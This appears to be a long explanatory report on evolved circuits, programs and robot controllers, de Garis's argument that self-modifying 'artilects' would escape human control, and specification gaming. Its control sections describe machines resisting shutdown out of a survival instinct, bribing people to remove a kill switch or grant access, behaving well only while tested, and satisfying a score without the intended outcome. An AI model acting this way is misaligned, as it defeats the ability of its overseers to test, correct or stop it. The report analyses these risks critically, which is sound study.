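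The hand-built oscillator also varied between chips, so dependence on the individual chip is not peculiar to evolution. But the hand-built one still oscillated on every chip, while the evolved circuit stopped working on two out of three. When the researchers heated the evolved circuit's own chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit behaved normally again once the chip cooled. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, it produced nothing for several minutes, until the chip had warmed itself up. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, though it had evolved for only 100 generations and wasn't very stable even at room temperature.

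Researchers have since repeated Thompson's experiment on a newer chip. For the 2022 tone discriminator, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one. This confirms that evolution can solve the task on a second kind of chip, but nobody appears to have reproduced the original circuit's behaviour on different hardware. No newer repetition seems to have appeared by late 2026. Anyone who wants to try can use BitstreamEvolution, an open-source program that works with an iCE40 and a cheap Arduino microcontroller.

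Other recent work lets evolution change less of the circuit. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) evolved the logical function of each node in a network that has feedback but no clock, using a hobbyist board with a modern Xilinx chip. The chip's reconfigurable lookup tables, small memories that define what each node computes, made this practical. Without them, each change would have required compiling a new configuration, which could take hours or days.

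Repair has also moved away from evolution. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) criticises evolutionary search for having to repeat the full computation for every circuit. It instead trains a neural network once to choose the gates' functions in many circuits. The network recovered more than 99.99 per cent of correct behaviour after random errors up to five times as extensive as those in its training, and it also worked on larger circuits than those it was trained on. Because it repairs digital logic, it would be of little use for a circuit whose timing depends on the physics of one chip.

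## Evolved programs and neural networks that other researchers tried to analyse

Unlike Thompson's circuit, an evolved computer program doesn't depend on hidden physical effects. Anyone can read its instructions and stop it after any step, so if people can't explain it, the difficulty must come from its design.

### Hillis's sorting networks

In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), Danny Hillis, co-founder of the computer company Thinking Machines, describes using simulated evolution to search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a program that puts numbers in order by following a fixed list of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are the wrong way round.

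Sorting four numbers takes five steps, each of which compares two positions and puts the smaller number in the lower one: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. It is easy to explain why this works. After the first two steps, the smallest number is in position 1 or 3 and the largest is in position 2 or 4. The third step therefore puts the smallest in position 1, the fourth puts the largest in position 4, and the fifth sorts the two in the middle.

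Finding a short network for 16 numbers is much harder. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that took 65 steps and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others got it down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later that year Green found a network with 60.

Hillis gave each candidate two versions of a 60-step list. The network had one step where the versions agreed and both steps where they differed, so it could have anywhere from 60 to 120 steps. The first 32 steps in the list came from a pattern that most of the best human designs shared, and only the other 28 started out random.

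The population was 65,536 candidates on a grid, and each bred with others nearby. The score was the proportion of test sequences that a network sorted correctly. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 steps, the same number as Bose and Nelson's. Different solutions had taken over different areas of the grid, crosses between them failed, and progress usually stopped. Most of the tests had also become useless, because almost every surviving network passed them.

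Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid got wrong. In a later interview, Hillis compared a good but imperfect network to being at the top of a small hill. As the tests evolve to exploit the imperfection, the hill shrinks and the network has to move to another one. With parasites, the best network had 61 steps, one more than Green's.

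In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said that he could see every line of the sorting programs he had evolved but "couldn't explain how they worked". He thought they might not be understandable at all, in the sense that nobody could tell a story about them. The explanation of the four-number network above is such a story. Hillis could follow any set of numbers through an evolved program, but he had no general explanation of why the program would sort every set.

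He could trust the result without one. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-number network works. Harvey and Marchal wanted this kind of exhaustive testing for evolved chips, and a computer can do it quickly for sorting networks.

Hillis's remark is also weak evidence that nobody could explain the programs, because his 1990 paper reports no attempt to analyse the 61-step network. If evolution had kept the 32 steps taken from human designs, an analyst could have started with those.

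### The cases in *Out of Control*

Kevin Kelly, executive editor of the magazine Wired, retold the experiment for general readers in *Out of Control* (1994). According to Tony Durham, who interviewed him, Kelly argues in the book that our creations work best when we let them fend and learn for themselves. Hillis told Kelly that people know only two ways to make extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution, and that evolution will make the more complex ones.

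Kelly made evolution look less dependent on human design than it was. He wrote that each sorter began as a random sequence of instructions, but more than half of its starting instructions came from human designs. He did correctly report that the best evolved sorter was one step longer than the shortest one designed by a human.

He also described a formula that John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, evolved to decide which of two intertwined spirals each of about 200 points lay on. Koza started with 10,000 random formulas and ended with one that classified every point correctly. Kelly called the result, a long tangle of sines, divisions and conditions, incomprehensible, but a few sentences later he reported that Koza had worked out how it did the job by going back through its ancestors. This method also helped Thompson and Layzell.

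Some of the formula's complexity is unnecessary. The formula includes y divided by y, which is 1, and adds the same two constants together in several places. The fitness score did not reward short formulas, so selection did not favour removing these parts. When Koza rewarded brevity from the start, he got simple formulas that performed poorly. He had some evidence that it was better to evolve a working formula first and shorten it afterwards.

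Tom Ray, who had built a simulated world of self-copying programs, told Kelly that another advantage of working inside a computer was that he could get information on anything in his world without disturbing it. Thompson and Layzell had no such access to their chip. Simulated neural networks are therefore a fairer test of whether evolved designs are inherently hard to understand.

### A robot that finds the centre of a room

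Inman Harvey told Taubes that nobody can analyse evolved robots, but several years earlier he had helped to explain two evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot, in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992). The three wrote that such analysis was essential if people were to stop treating evolved networks as "magical black boxes".

The robot had two wheels, six touch sensors and two very simple eyes, each of which measured only brightness. It moved around a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. At each moment it scored

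exp(−s r<sup>2</sup>)

where r is its distance from the centre and s is a constant, chosen so that a robot near the wall scored nothing. Fitness was the total over a trial, and only the worst of eight trials counted. The genotype set the direction and width of the eyes' view as well as the network's wiring.

The researchers evolved eight populations of 60 networks for 100 generations and examined the best one from each. The overall winner had 15 units. Each unit added up its inputs, added some random noise and passed on about half the total, up to a maximum of 1. If its inputs were strong enough, it could also send a veto, which cut another unit's ordinary output to zero.

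Cliff and his colleagues could not tell from the wiring diagram how the network worked. They first deleted units that had no outputs. Then they recorded every unit's activity while the robot moved, and deleted those that played no part in steering by sight. Eleven units remained. Some of these were supposed to handle touch, but they had evolved into links in the visual pathway.

Finally, the researchers switched off the noise inside the network. The robot performed almost as well, and the pattern of activity became much clearer. They pointed out that biologists can't do this with a real nervous system.

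The explanation depends mainly on unit 2. When an eye receives plenty of light, unit 2 becomes active and vetoes unit 12, one of four units that drive the wheels. When the light dims, the veto stops. The left wheel's speed is the output of unit 11 minus that of unit 12, and the right wheel's is the output of unit 13 minus that of unit 14.

| Phase | Unit 2 | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
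| First approach | active | half speed forwards | stopped | tight turn |
| Brief transition | inactive | stopped | half speed forwards | tight turn the other way |
| Second approach | active | half speed forwards | full speed forwards | wide turn towards the centre |
| Spin | inactive | half speed backwards | half speed forwards | spins on the spot |

The robot first turns to face the dark wall. The light level falls, unit 2 stops silencing unit 12, and unit 12 switches on units 13 and 14. When the robot turns away from the wall, the light level rises and unit 2 silences unit 12 again. Unit 14 then switches off too, but unit 13 stays on because it excites itself.

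Unit 13 acts as a memory, so the two approach phases differ even though unit 2 is active in both. Bright light produces a tight turn before the transition and a wide one after it. At the centre, the robot's eyes see more of the dark walls, so unit 2 becomes inactive and the robot spins. If it drifts too far out, the light gets brighter and it resumes the wide turn.

Cliff and colleagues wrote that this appeared to account for everything the robot did without internal noise. With noise, unit 13 sometimes switches on or off at random, so the robot may alternate between the two kinds of approach, but unit 2 still determines when it spins. They inferred the mechanism from recordings and did not report disabling unit 2 to test it.

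The explanation also showed that the controller depended on the arena's proportions, a weakness the fitness score had not revealed. The brightness at the centre depends on the height of the walls relative to the width of the floor, and every trial had used the same arena. The researchers had begun to vary the arena's dimensions to evolve controllers that would work in any circular arena.

The second-best network produced similar behaviour through a very different mechanism. The robot's eyes pointed 60 degrees to either side instead of 6, and the network drove it backwards using only the right eye. When that eye received enough light, one unit vetoed another and the robot turned tightly. Away from the centre, turning soon reduced the light reaching the eye, which ended the turn. The robot therefore went mostly straight, with short bursts of turning, until it reached the centre.

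The runner-up worked differently from the winner, so an explanation of the winner would not have covered it. The researchers added that almost none of the networks they had analysed had a clearly identifiable structure, which made the analysis harder but didn't prevent it.

### When the noise does some of the work

Switching off the noise would have been a mistake with some other networks from the same group. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, found that nearly all their successful networks contained a unit that could switch itself on without any input. They called it a generator unit and explained it mathematically. If a unit feeds its output back to itself, then between the limits of 0 and 1

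O<sub>t</sub> = k(O<sub>t−1</sub> + n<sub>t</sub>)

Here O<sub>t</sub> is the output at time t, n<sub>t</sub> is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and k is the strength of the feedback. Each feedback connection adds 0.5 to k, so k is 1.5 with three connections.

If the output starts at 0, negative noise can't push it lower, but positive noise raises it a little, and the feedback then multiplies it by 1.5 at every step. It almost always reaches 1 within 40 steps. After that, even the worst noise gives 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35, which the upper limit cuts back to 1, so the unit stays fully on until another unit vetoes it. With only two connections, k is 1, and the same noise would reduce the output to 0.9. Three is therefore the smallest number of connections that keeps the unit fully on.

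In an early network that used only the touch sensors, a generator unit ran the right wheel at full speed and the left at half speed, so the robot drove in circles. Fifty generations later, the best robot followed a wider path that scored better. One of its units received inputs of about 1.0, 0.25 and 0.1 and passed on half the total, about 0.67, which is almost exactly the boundary between half and full speed for the right wheel. Noise varied the output between 0.55 and 0.79, so the wheel kept changing speed and the robot alternated between circling and driving straight.

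Without noise, the output would have stayed on one side of the boundary and the wheel would have kept a constant speed. Husbands and colleagues thought this tightly tuned oscillator would have been difficult to design by hand, but explaining it takes little more than addition once someone has found the few units that matter.

### Walking without a division of labour

Randall Beer, Hillel Chiel and John Gallagher studied evolved networks that produce the rhythm of walking. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (1999), they compared large populations of networks with three, four or five neurons. A CPG, or central pattern generator, is a neural circuit that can produce a rhythm by itself.

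They could not rely on the wiring to find common principles, because successful networks differed widely in their connections and settings. Instead they looked for dynamical modules, which are groups of neurons that switch together from one nearly steady state to another while the signals from the other neurons stay roughly constant. An analyst can then study one switch at a time instead of following every neuron.

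A module's new state disturbs the balance of the next module, which then switches and disturbs another, until the chain returns to the first module and the cycle repeats. This description fitted the ten best networks of each size. It could also explain how long each phase of the rhythm lasted and predict the effects of changing a network's settings.

But a dynamical module isn't a part in the engineer's sense, because only some of the single-neuron modules had a specific function, and in many networks the grouping of neurons changed during a single cycle. The researchers also had to analyse the mechanics of the model body before they could relate the neurons' activity to walking. They concluded that, without other constraints, there was no compelling reason to expect larger circuits to divide into functional parts. Performance improved with more neurons, so a search for better walkers would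 tend to produce larger circuits.

Beer (2003) used the same general approach in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* to study an evolved agent that caught circles and avoided diamonds. He analysed the whole system of brain, body and surroundings, then the interaction between agent and surroundings, and finally the neurons.

It can also be hard to tell which parts matter. *Behavior control in the sensorimotor loop with short-term synaptic dynamics* (2014) describes evolved walking controllers with an extra neuron that made the output alternate rapidly between two values. Every controller that moved the body forwards had such a neuron, and walking broke down when the researchers suppressed the alternation, although it had looked superfluous or even harmful.

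### Were the systems inherently opaque?

These systems differed in several ways that affected how hard they were to explain:

| System | Size | Access to the inside | Noise | Attempt at an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis's best sorter | 61 steps | complete | none | none in the 1990 paper |
| Koza's spiral formula | one long formula | complete, including ancestors | none | Koza traced how it worked |
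| Best Sussex controller | 15 units | complete | researchers could switch it off | explained all noise-free behaviour they observed |
| Evolved walking networks | 3 to 5 neurons | complete | none | explained the rhythm, often without giving each part a function |
| De Garis's line detector | up to 1,152 neurons | complete in principle | none | none reported |
| Thompson's circuit | 32 working cells | partial, and measuring could disturb it | unavoidable | explained much of it, but not the timer |

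Researchers were able to explain the Sussex controllers with skill and effort, so evolved systems are not inherently opaque. The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that evolution does not favour systems that are easy to explain unless being easy to explain improves their score. This is why Koza's formula kept its clutter and why a touch unit could end up handling vision.

Hillis also wanted a different kind of explanation than the Sussex researchers did. He wanted to know why a program sorts every possible set of numbers, while they wanted to know how a robot reached the centre of one arena. Their account doesn't prove that the robot will get there from every starting position. A step-by-step description would have answered their question but not his, since he could already see all the steps.

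The successes are a poor guide to larger systems, because the researchers deliberately kept their networks small. In *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues say that the small size of their evolved robot controllers makes a thorough investigation possible. Nobody could draw a network of 1,000 units on a page and follow each unit through four phases, because it has almost half a million pairs of units, compared with 105 in a network of 15.

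Analysts of larger networks may have to settle for a less detailed explanation. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, studied walking controllers produced by training rather than evolution. They examined the activity of all the units together and found that a few patterns described most of it during walking. Controllers that were easily disrupted also had more unstable resting states and balanced worse when told to stand still. The analysis helps explain why some controllers are fragile, but not what each unit does.

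Hillis's example of a system that nobody can explain was a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. He said biologists know all of its few hundred neurons and how they connect, but still can't say how its nervous system works. The Sussex research gives some reason for optimism, because it explained a 15-unit robot controller whose wiring diagram hadn't been enough to explain it either. The researchers understood the controller only after they had recorded every unit while the robot was moving.

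## From machines nobody understands to machines nobody controls

The networks the Sussex researchers dissected stayed the same from one trial to the next, whereas de Garis's warning about losing control concerns machines that would keep changing themselves. He set out the warning in an essay he wrote in May 1989, three years before he thought of evolving a chip's wiring. It therefore didn't come from his work on hardware, though he later used that work to support it.

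### The argument of 1989

*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) compares the artilect with a human brain. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. Genes fix the architecture of a human brain, but an artilect could keep adding components. It could also run what de Garis called Darwinian experiments, trying out changes on all or part of itself and keeping the ones that worked. Each improvement would make the next one faster, until artilects saw people as people see mice.

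The changes would be random, and people wouldn't be intelligent enough to work out their implications. Some changes might affect the artilect's "moral circuits", which make it feel sympathy for human beings. If materials ran short, artilects without that sympathy might remove the inferior species that used the most. De Garis pointed out that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle.

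De Garis concluded that a built-in moral code would give no lasting protection. The best-known such code is the Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 science fiction story by Isaac Asimov. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. De Garis wrote that "Asimov's robots were not artilects", and he thought the laws unsuitable for machines that make random changes to themselves.

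De Garis (2001) returned to the subject in *The Artilect War*. A correspondent had suggested putting "respect for humanity" into the basic software of early artilects so that later generations would inherit it. De Garis replied that an artilect's circuits would grow from instructions, as the circuits in his own modules did. Random mutations of the instructions would produce different circuits, so respect built into one generation might be missing from the next. He added that a sufficiently smart artilect could undo its human programming if it chose to.

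### Testing the premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. An artilect improves itself by making random changes to its own structure and keeping those that work.
2. People cannot foresee what a change will do.
3. The circuits that make the artilect care about people can change like any others.
4. Nothing reliably rejects a change that makes it care less.
5. People cannot correct or stop the artilect afterwards, because it is far more intelligent than they are.

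If all five are true, people can never be sure that an artilect will stay friendly. De Garis claimed only that, and he acknowledged in the book that the chance of extermination might be remote.

He also made the conclusion partly a matter of definition. He accepted that people would build machines that were both really intelligent and totally obedient, but he didn't count these as artilects. "An artilect, by definition, is beyond our control," he wrote. He therefore still needed premises to establish that a very intelligent machine has to be an artilect in this sense.

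De Garis thought that artilects, machines much cleverer than people, would improve themselves by trial and error, making random changes to their own workings. His reason was that an artilect the size of an asteroid might have 10<sup>40</sup> components, and nobody could design anything so complex. He thought that even the artilects would probably not understand how they worked. But in the same book he predicted an "intelligence theory" that would explain, from the wiring of neurons, why Einstein was smarter than most people. With such a theory, engineers could design brains more directly, and an artilect could predict at least some effects of a change before making it.

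De Garis's experiments give this premise little support. His modules stopped improving on fairly modest tasks, and complexity independence helps only while fitness keeps rising. Random search might be one of an artilect's methods, but he didn't show that it would be the main one.

People can know where a machine's actions will lead without being able to predict what it will do next. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because if they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend to lead to a win, because they knew what the program was searching for. This confidence requires the machine's goal to stay the same, so de Garis's argument depends heavily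 on whether the moral circuits can change.

The moral circuits are physical, so they can change. A random search can alter only what it has access to. De Garis's genetic algorithm never changed the rules of the cellular automaton, and Thompson's had no access to the equipment that measured the score. A designer could likewise protect a prohibition by leaving it out of the genotype.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because a rule against harming people relies on other circuits to recognise people and predict harm. If those circuits change, the rule may apply to different things even though it remains as its designer wrote it. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Sussex robots, where units intended for touch evolved into links in the visual pathway.

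A mutation that removes a prohibition will not spread if selection eliminates the mutants that carry it. In de Garis's laboratory, people decided how to score the mutants, but an artilect would do its own scoring. De Garis argued that any machine must have some top-level structures, which he called "givens", that no higher structure evaluates. He questioned how an artilect that changed its givens could tell whether the change was an improvement.

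In biology the standard is survival, and de Garis thought artilects might have no other. He noticed that this would also cause trouble among the artilects, since a modified offspring might refuse to let its parents terminate it as a failed experiment. The survival standard would favour friendly artilects only while people could shut down unfriendly ones, much as breeding favours docile cattle.

But an artilect could judge a proposed change to itself by the goals it already has. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with Gandhi, who did not want to kill people and so would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to. They think most self-modifying minds would probably keep their goals for the same reason, even if they could rewrite all their own software. This is a strong reply to de Garis's remark that artilects could undo their programming, because being able to undo it does not give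 them a reason to want to.

The reply is weaker against random experiments, because it assumes Gandhi knows what the pill does. An artilect that cannot foresee the effect of a mutation might damage its goals by mistake. It would have a reason to avoid such experiments, or to test them on a copy first, but it might still miss the damage.

A simple calculation shows how much such mistakes matter. Suppose each change has a probability p of damaging the moral circuits without the artilect noticing, and that the changes are independent. The probability that the circuits are still intact after n changes is

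(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is one in a thousand, the chance that the protection survives is about 37 per cent after 1,000 changes and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. If a check catches 99 per cent of the damage, the chance still falls to 37 per cent after 100,000 changes. De Garis is right that the protection does not last if the error rate stays constant, however small it is.

But a machine that gets better at redesigning itself might also get better at checking its work. If the error rate p started at one in a thousand and halved with every change, the total risk would never exceed one in 500. Halving every time is optimistic, but a slower fall could also keep the total risk low, and de Garis gave no reason to rule that out.

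### What opacity contributes

The fifth premise, that people couldn't stop an artilect, concerns its intelligence and has little to do with whether anyone understands it. Some systems that the report has already described, together with Deep Blue, help to separate the ingredients:

| System | Hard to understand or predict | Changes itself | More capable than its builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone discriminator | yes | no | no |
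| Ray's self-copying programs | open to full inspection | yes | no |
| Deep Blue | individual moves only | no | at chess |
| De Garis's artilect | yes | yes | at everything |

People could switch off the first three at any time. Thompson's circuit was at least as hard to understand as anything de Garis built, but the worst it could do was output the wrong voltage.

A very intelligent machine that could not modify itself might still have bad goals, but a good rule that worked at the start would keep working. If a machine lacked superior intelligence, it might turn hostile, but people would have a good chance of noticing and stopping it. Opacity makes these dangers worse because it hides changes in the machine until it acts. People could lose control even without opacity, since they might be able to read every change in an artilect's circuits and still be too slow to do anything about it.

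De Garis did not expect opacity alone to make him lose control of his machines. In a 1997 interview he said he expected his kitten robot to do "more or less" what its designers intended. In the 2001 book he wrote that the creators of early artilects would understand them reasonably well and could predict their behaviour in broad terms. He applied this to the brains he hoped to build within a few years, although he usually made no attempt to understand the modules inside them.

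In the book, he also softened his claim about the modules. He supposed that a truly motivated person might be able to analyse one step by step, but thought the result would not help anyone design another. "Analysis is possible, prediction is difficult," he wrote. That is a fair objection to using analysis to design modules, but it matters less for control, where the aim is to find out what one particular module will do.

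### Control without understanding

The builders of evolved circuits had several ways to control them without being able to explain how they worked. These methods all work well on a chip, and each depends on a limit to what the chip can do.

The most basic way to control an evolved machine is to select for the behaviour one wants. This gives people control as long as they choose which candidates have offspring, but a machine that conducts its own experiments makes that choice itself. Selection also acts only on the behaviour that people observe. Unlike a tone discriminator, an artilect might be able to tell that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

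More thorough testing has the same problem and adds others. De Garis imagined the artilects' supporters proposing to test each model in the factory before selling it. He expected their opponents to answer that the test itself could be dangerous, because a machine near the human level might suddenly become far more intelligent and escape control. He thought such a jump unlikely because he expected researchers to work out the brain piece by piece over many decades, but he admitted he might be wrong.

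Factory test results can also become outdated if a machine changes after passing. De Garis expected household robots to modify their circuits as they learned, so a robot might be very different a year after its test. Thompson could test a circuit on hot and cold chips and trust the results because the configuration stayed the same. A self-modifying machine would need retesting after every important change, and somebody would have to know which changes were important.

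A reset can help even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Every high input returned the tone discriminator to a stable state, and the circuit had no way to prevent this. Restoring an artilect from a stored copy would likewise undo any change to its moral circuits. But people would have to notice the change first, and the artilect would have to let them restore the copy.

Many people asked de Garis why humans couldn't simply use a kill switch, and one correspondent suggested putting a bomb in every machine. De Garis thought this might work for an isolated artilect. But if the artilect were a network people depended on, destroying it might do as much harm as destroying the internet and all the world's computers. A smart artilect with a survival instinct would also want to remove the bomb, and might offer somebody money or a cure for cancer to do it.

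De Garis assumed that artilects would have a survival instinct. This is reasonable if they choose changes to themselves by how well those changes help them survive, but less so if people design their motives. Even without such an instinct, a machine might resist being switched off because it could not then achieve its other goals.

The simpler monitoring system that Thompson and Layzell proposed works well when failure is easy to define. A monitor for the tone discriminator could detect brief spikes in an output that should be steady, and its designers wouldn't need to know how the circuit kept time.

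Harm to people is much harder to define. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that for a machine acting in many unfamiliar situations, there may be no simple rule for identifying good actions. Judging an action requires predicting its consequences. A simple monitor can't do this for a plan too complicated for it to analyze, and a monitor capable enough to do it would also need checking.

People could also limit what the machine can do. Another correspondent told de Garis that machines can't fire nuclear missiles unless somebody gives them access. De Garis answered that an artilect could bargain for access by offering people something valuable, such as a way to run the global economy without major business cycles. He conceded that people could cut it off from the world almost completely, but said there would then be no point in building it.

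That last claim is too strong. Exhaustive testing could prove Hillis's sorting networks correct even though he couldn't explain them. An isolated machine that supplied only answers that could be fully checked could be useful without anyone having to trust it. But most of the products de Garis expected, such as teaching machines and economic advisers, would give answers that nobody could check that thoroughly.

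### Designing the motives

These methods all try to restrain a machine that might have the wrong motives. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to design those motives from the start. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argues that people have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them but are free to design the motives of machines. If he is right, engineers don't have to leave an artilect's moral circuits to evolution, even if they evolve other parts of it.

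Hibbard agreed with de Garis that Asimov's laws would fail, but for a different reason. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he points out that laws are always ambiguous and sometimes conflict, so somebody has to interpret them. The laws are no safeguard if the machines interpret them, and the cases will be too complex for people to handle. This objection applies even to a machine that never changes.

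He proposed shaping the values that guide a machine's learning. Relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and behaviour. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy in the long term. These machines would not value their own interests for their own sake. They might come to pursue some, such as better predictions, but only as a means of serving people.

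This answers the claim that a machine's motives have to evolve, but it doesn't explain how the hard-wired values would survive repeated redesign, which de Garis doubted. Critics also objected that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd because a very intelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than people do, and would keep relearning how to do so. But a machine might know that a doll isn't a person and still make more dolls if its reward counted them. The relearning would have to correct the reward as well as the machine's knowledge.

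In *Comments 1 rebuttal*, his reply to comments on the 2005 paper, Hibbard wrote that machines valuing everyone's happiness was a prescription for designers, not a prediction. He wanted a broad public movement to demand regulation of machines' values, and public research money so that regulated projects would outcompete illegal ones. He also accepted that minds are especially hard to predict, and more so as they grow more intelligent.

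Bostrom and Yudkowsky put more weight on being able to check a design. They imagine a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants even though it has no data on their race. If the software is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a more transparent method, such as a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the software was using applicants' addresses. They therefore want systems that are open to inspection and predictable to the people they affect.

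In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't expect anyone to predict every action of a machine with general intelligence. They compare its builder to an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that it is very safe. People could trust that assurance only if inspectors could verify what the machine was trying to do. This is harder than what Thompson and Layzell did. They showed that the tone discriminator would keep resetting itself, but a circuit like that has no aims to inspect.

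The two authors also suspected that genetic algorithms were a poor way to build machines whose goals would stay predictable through repeated self-improvement. They preferred methods based on probability theory, a preference they called controversial. To that extent they agreed with de Garis about evolved minds, but he thought evolution was the only way to build an artilect, while they took the danger as a reason to look for another.

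They did not think permanent values were enough, either. If Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the morals of ancient Greece, it might have accepted slavery forever. Random changes to its values would not have helped, since most would have been foolish or meaningless. A good design would have to allow moral progress without the kind of drift that de Garis feared.

In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenge researchers to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values, however often the systems improve themselves. They consider it misguided to rely on constraining a machine's behaviour. De Garis also had little faith in constraints, but he thought no one could guarantee that a machine would stay friendly.

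By 2012 de Garis had another argument against such guarantees. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he feared that cosmic rays would damage the molecule-sized circuits of a "human friendly" machine. Its values could then change without the machine or anyone else intending it. A proof about the design would not prevent this, because the rays would damage the hardware.

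Engineers typically guard against random damage by keeping several copies of the data and going with the majority. If each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. More copies and frequent repairs would reduce the risk further, though never to zero. Even so, cosmic rays are a much weaker objection than deliberate self-experiment, because a machine that wanted to keep its values would want to repair the damage.

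### Why de Garis went on building

De Garis expected humanity to divide over whether to build artilects. He called those in favour Cosmists, because they would think on the scale of the cosmos, and those against Terrans ("Terras" in the 1990 essay), from the Latin for earth. He predicted that the two sides would eventually fight a war that killed billions of people.

In the 2001 book, the unpredictability of evolved machines is an argument for the Terrans. De Garis considered it very strong, and because he had introduced evolutionary engineering, he felt partly responsible for the suffering he foresaw. Yet he was a Cosmist who described building godlike machines as a lifetime's dream and a religion. He could accept that people might lose control of artilects and still want to build them because he thought failing to create a higher form of intelligence would also be a tragedy.

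He also doubted that giving up his own research would achieve much, because companies would still want to sell smarter robots and neither the United States nor China would let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. He thought brain builders should at least warn the public in time, and recalled that too many of the physicists who built nuclear weapons had qualms only after the bombs had fallen. He gave no clear answer when he asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions would die. Part of him would go ahead, though he also found the idea repulsive.

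His audiences were divided as well. In *The Artilect War*, a later conference paper with the same title as the book, de Garis reports that when he asked them to vote on building artilects, 40 to 60 per cent usually voted in favour. Others disliked the way he put the question. On a mailing list in June 2000, Anders Sandberg wrote that de Garis was exaggerating and might be worsening the conflict he wanted to avoid, but credited him with trying to think ahead.

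None of de Garis's machines tested his prediction. The CAM-Brain project ended before anyone had assembled a brain, and its modules did not change after they evolved. When he wrote the conference paper, he was about to start the China-Brain Project, a four-year plan to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules for 3 million yuan. People would again choose what to evolve, and none of the machines he had built by then could redesign itself.

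## Evolution that satisfied the score in unintended ways

Experimenters usually lose control of an evolutionary search by choosing a score that rewards something they don't want, which the search then produces. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". De Garis feared a different loss of control, in which machines would change their own goals.

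People easily confuse satisfying a score without producing the intended outcome with reaching that outcome by a strange route. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* has examples of both. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground. He was hoping for limbs or snake-like movements, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over and couldn't walk at all. Another team wanted the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk without its feet touching the ground. They thought this was impossible until they watched a simulated robot do it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

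Thompson's final circuit is like the robot. It distinguished the two tones as he intended, but in a way he had not foreseen.

### A reward for copying the input

Specification gaming occurred on a small scale earlier in Thompson's work. When he set both calibration constants in his fitness formula to 1, circuits that only copied the input to the output scored above zero, because the integrator that measured average voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones.

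The constants he finally chose, which cancelled this error, differ by about 0.66 per cent, so the integrator must have read a copied 1 kHz wave about 0.66 per cent higher than a copied 10 kHz wave. That is equivalent to a gap of less than 0.02 volts, whereas a perfect circuit has a gap of 5 volts.

This tiny reward was enough to trap the search because, under rank selection, the size of a circuit's lead made no difference. Thompson called the copying circuits an "inescapable local optimum", meaning that small changes only lowered their scores. With the new constants, copying added nothing to the score, and the search got past these circuits.

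Thompson could fix the problem without knowing how any of the circuits worked. He only had to notice what the score was rewarding.

The output's polarity reversed during the run, but this did no harm because the formula used an absolute value, so it didn't matter which tone produced the high voltage. If Thompson had needed a high voltage for the 1 kHz tone in particular, the same formula would have given a perfect score to a circuit that always produced it for the other tone.

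### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes physical circuits that scored well but failed at their task. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz without the capacitor that normally sets the timing. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to put on a chip. The tone discriminator had given reason to think that evolution might find a substitute in the stray properties of the components.

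Layzell used his evolvable motherboard, a triangular grid of electronic switches that a computer could set in less than a millisecond. He plugged in ten transistors, and each genotype determined how the switches connected them. The switches were made of semiconductors and had some resistance and capacitance, so they could also become working parts of a circuit.

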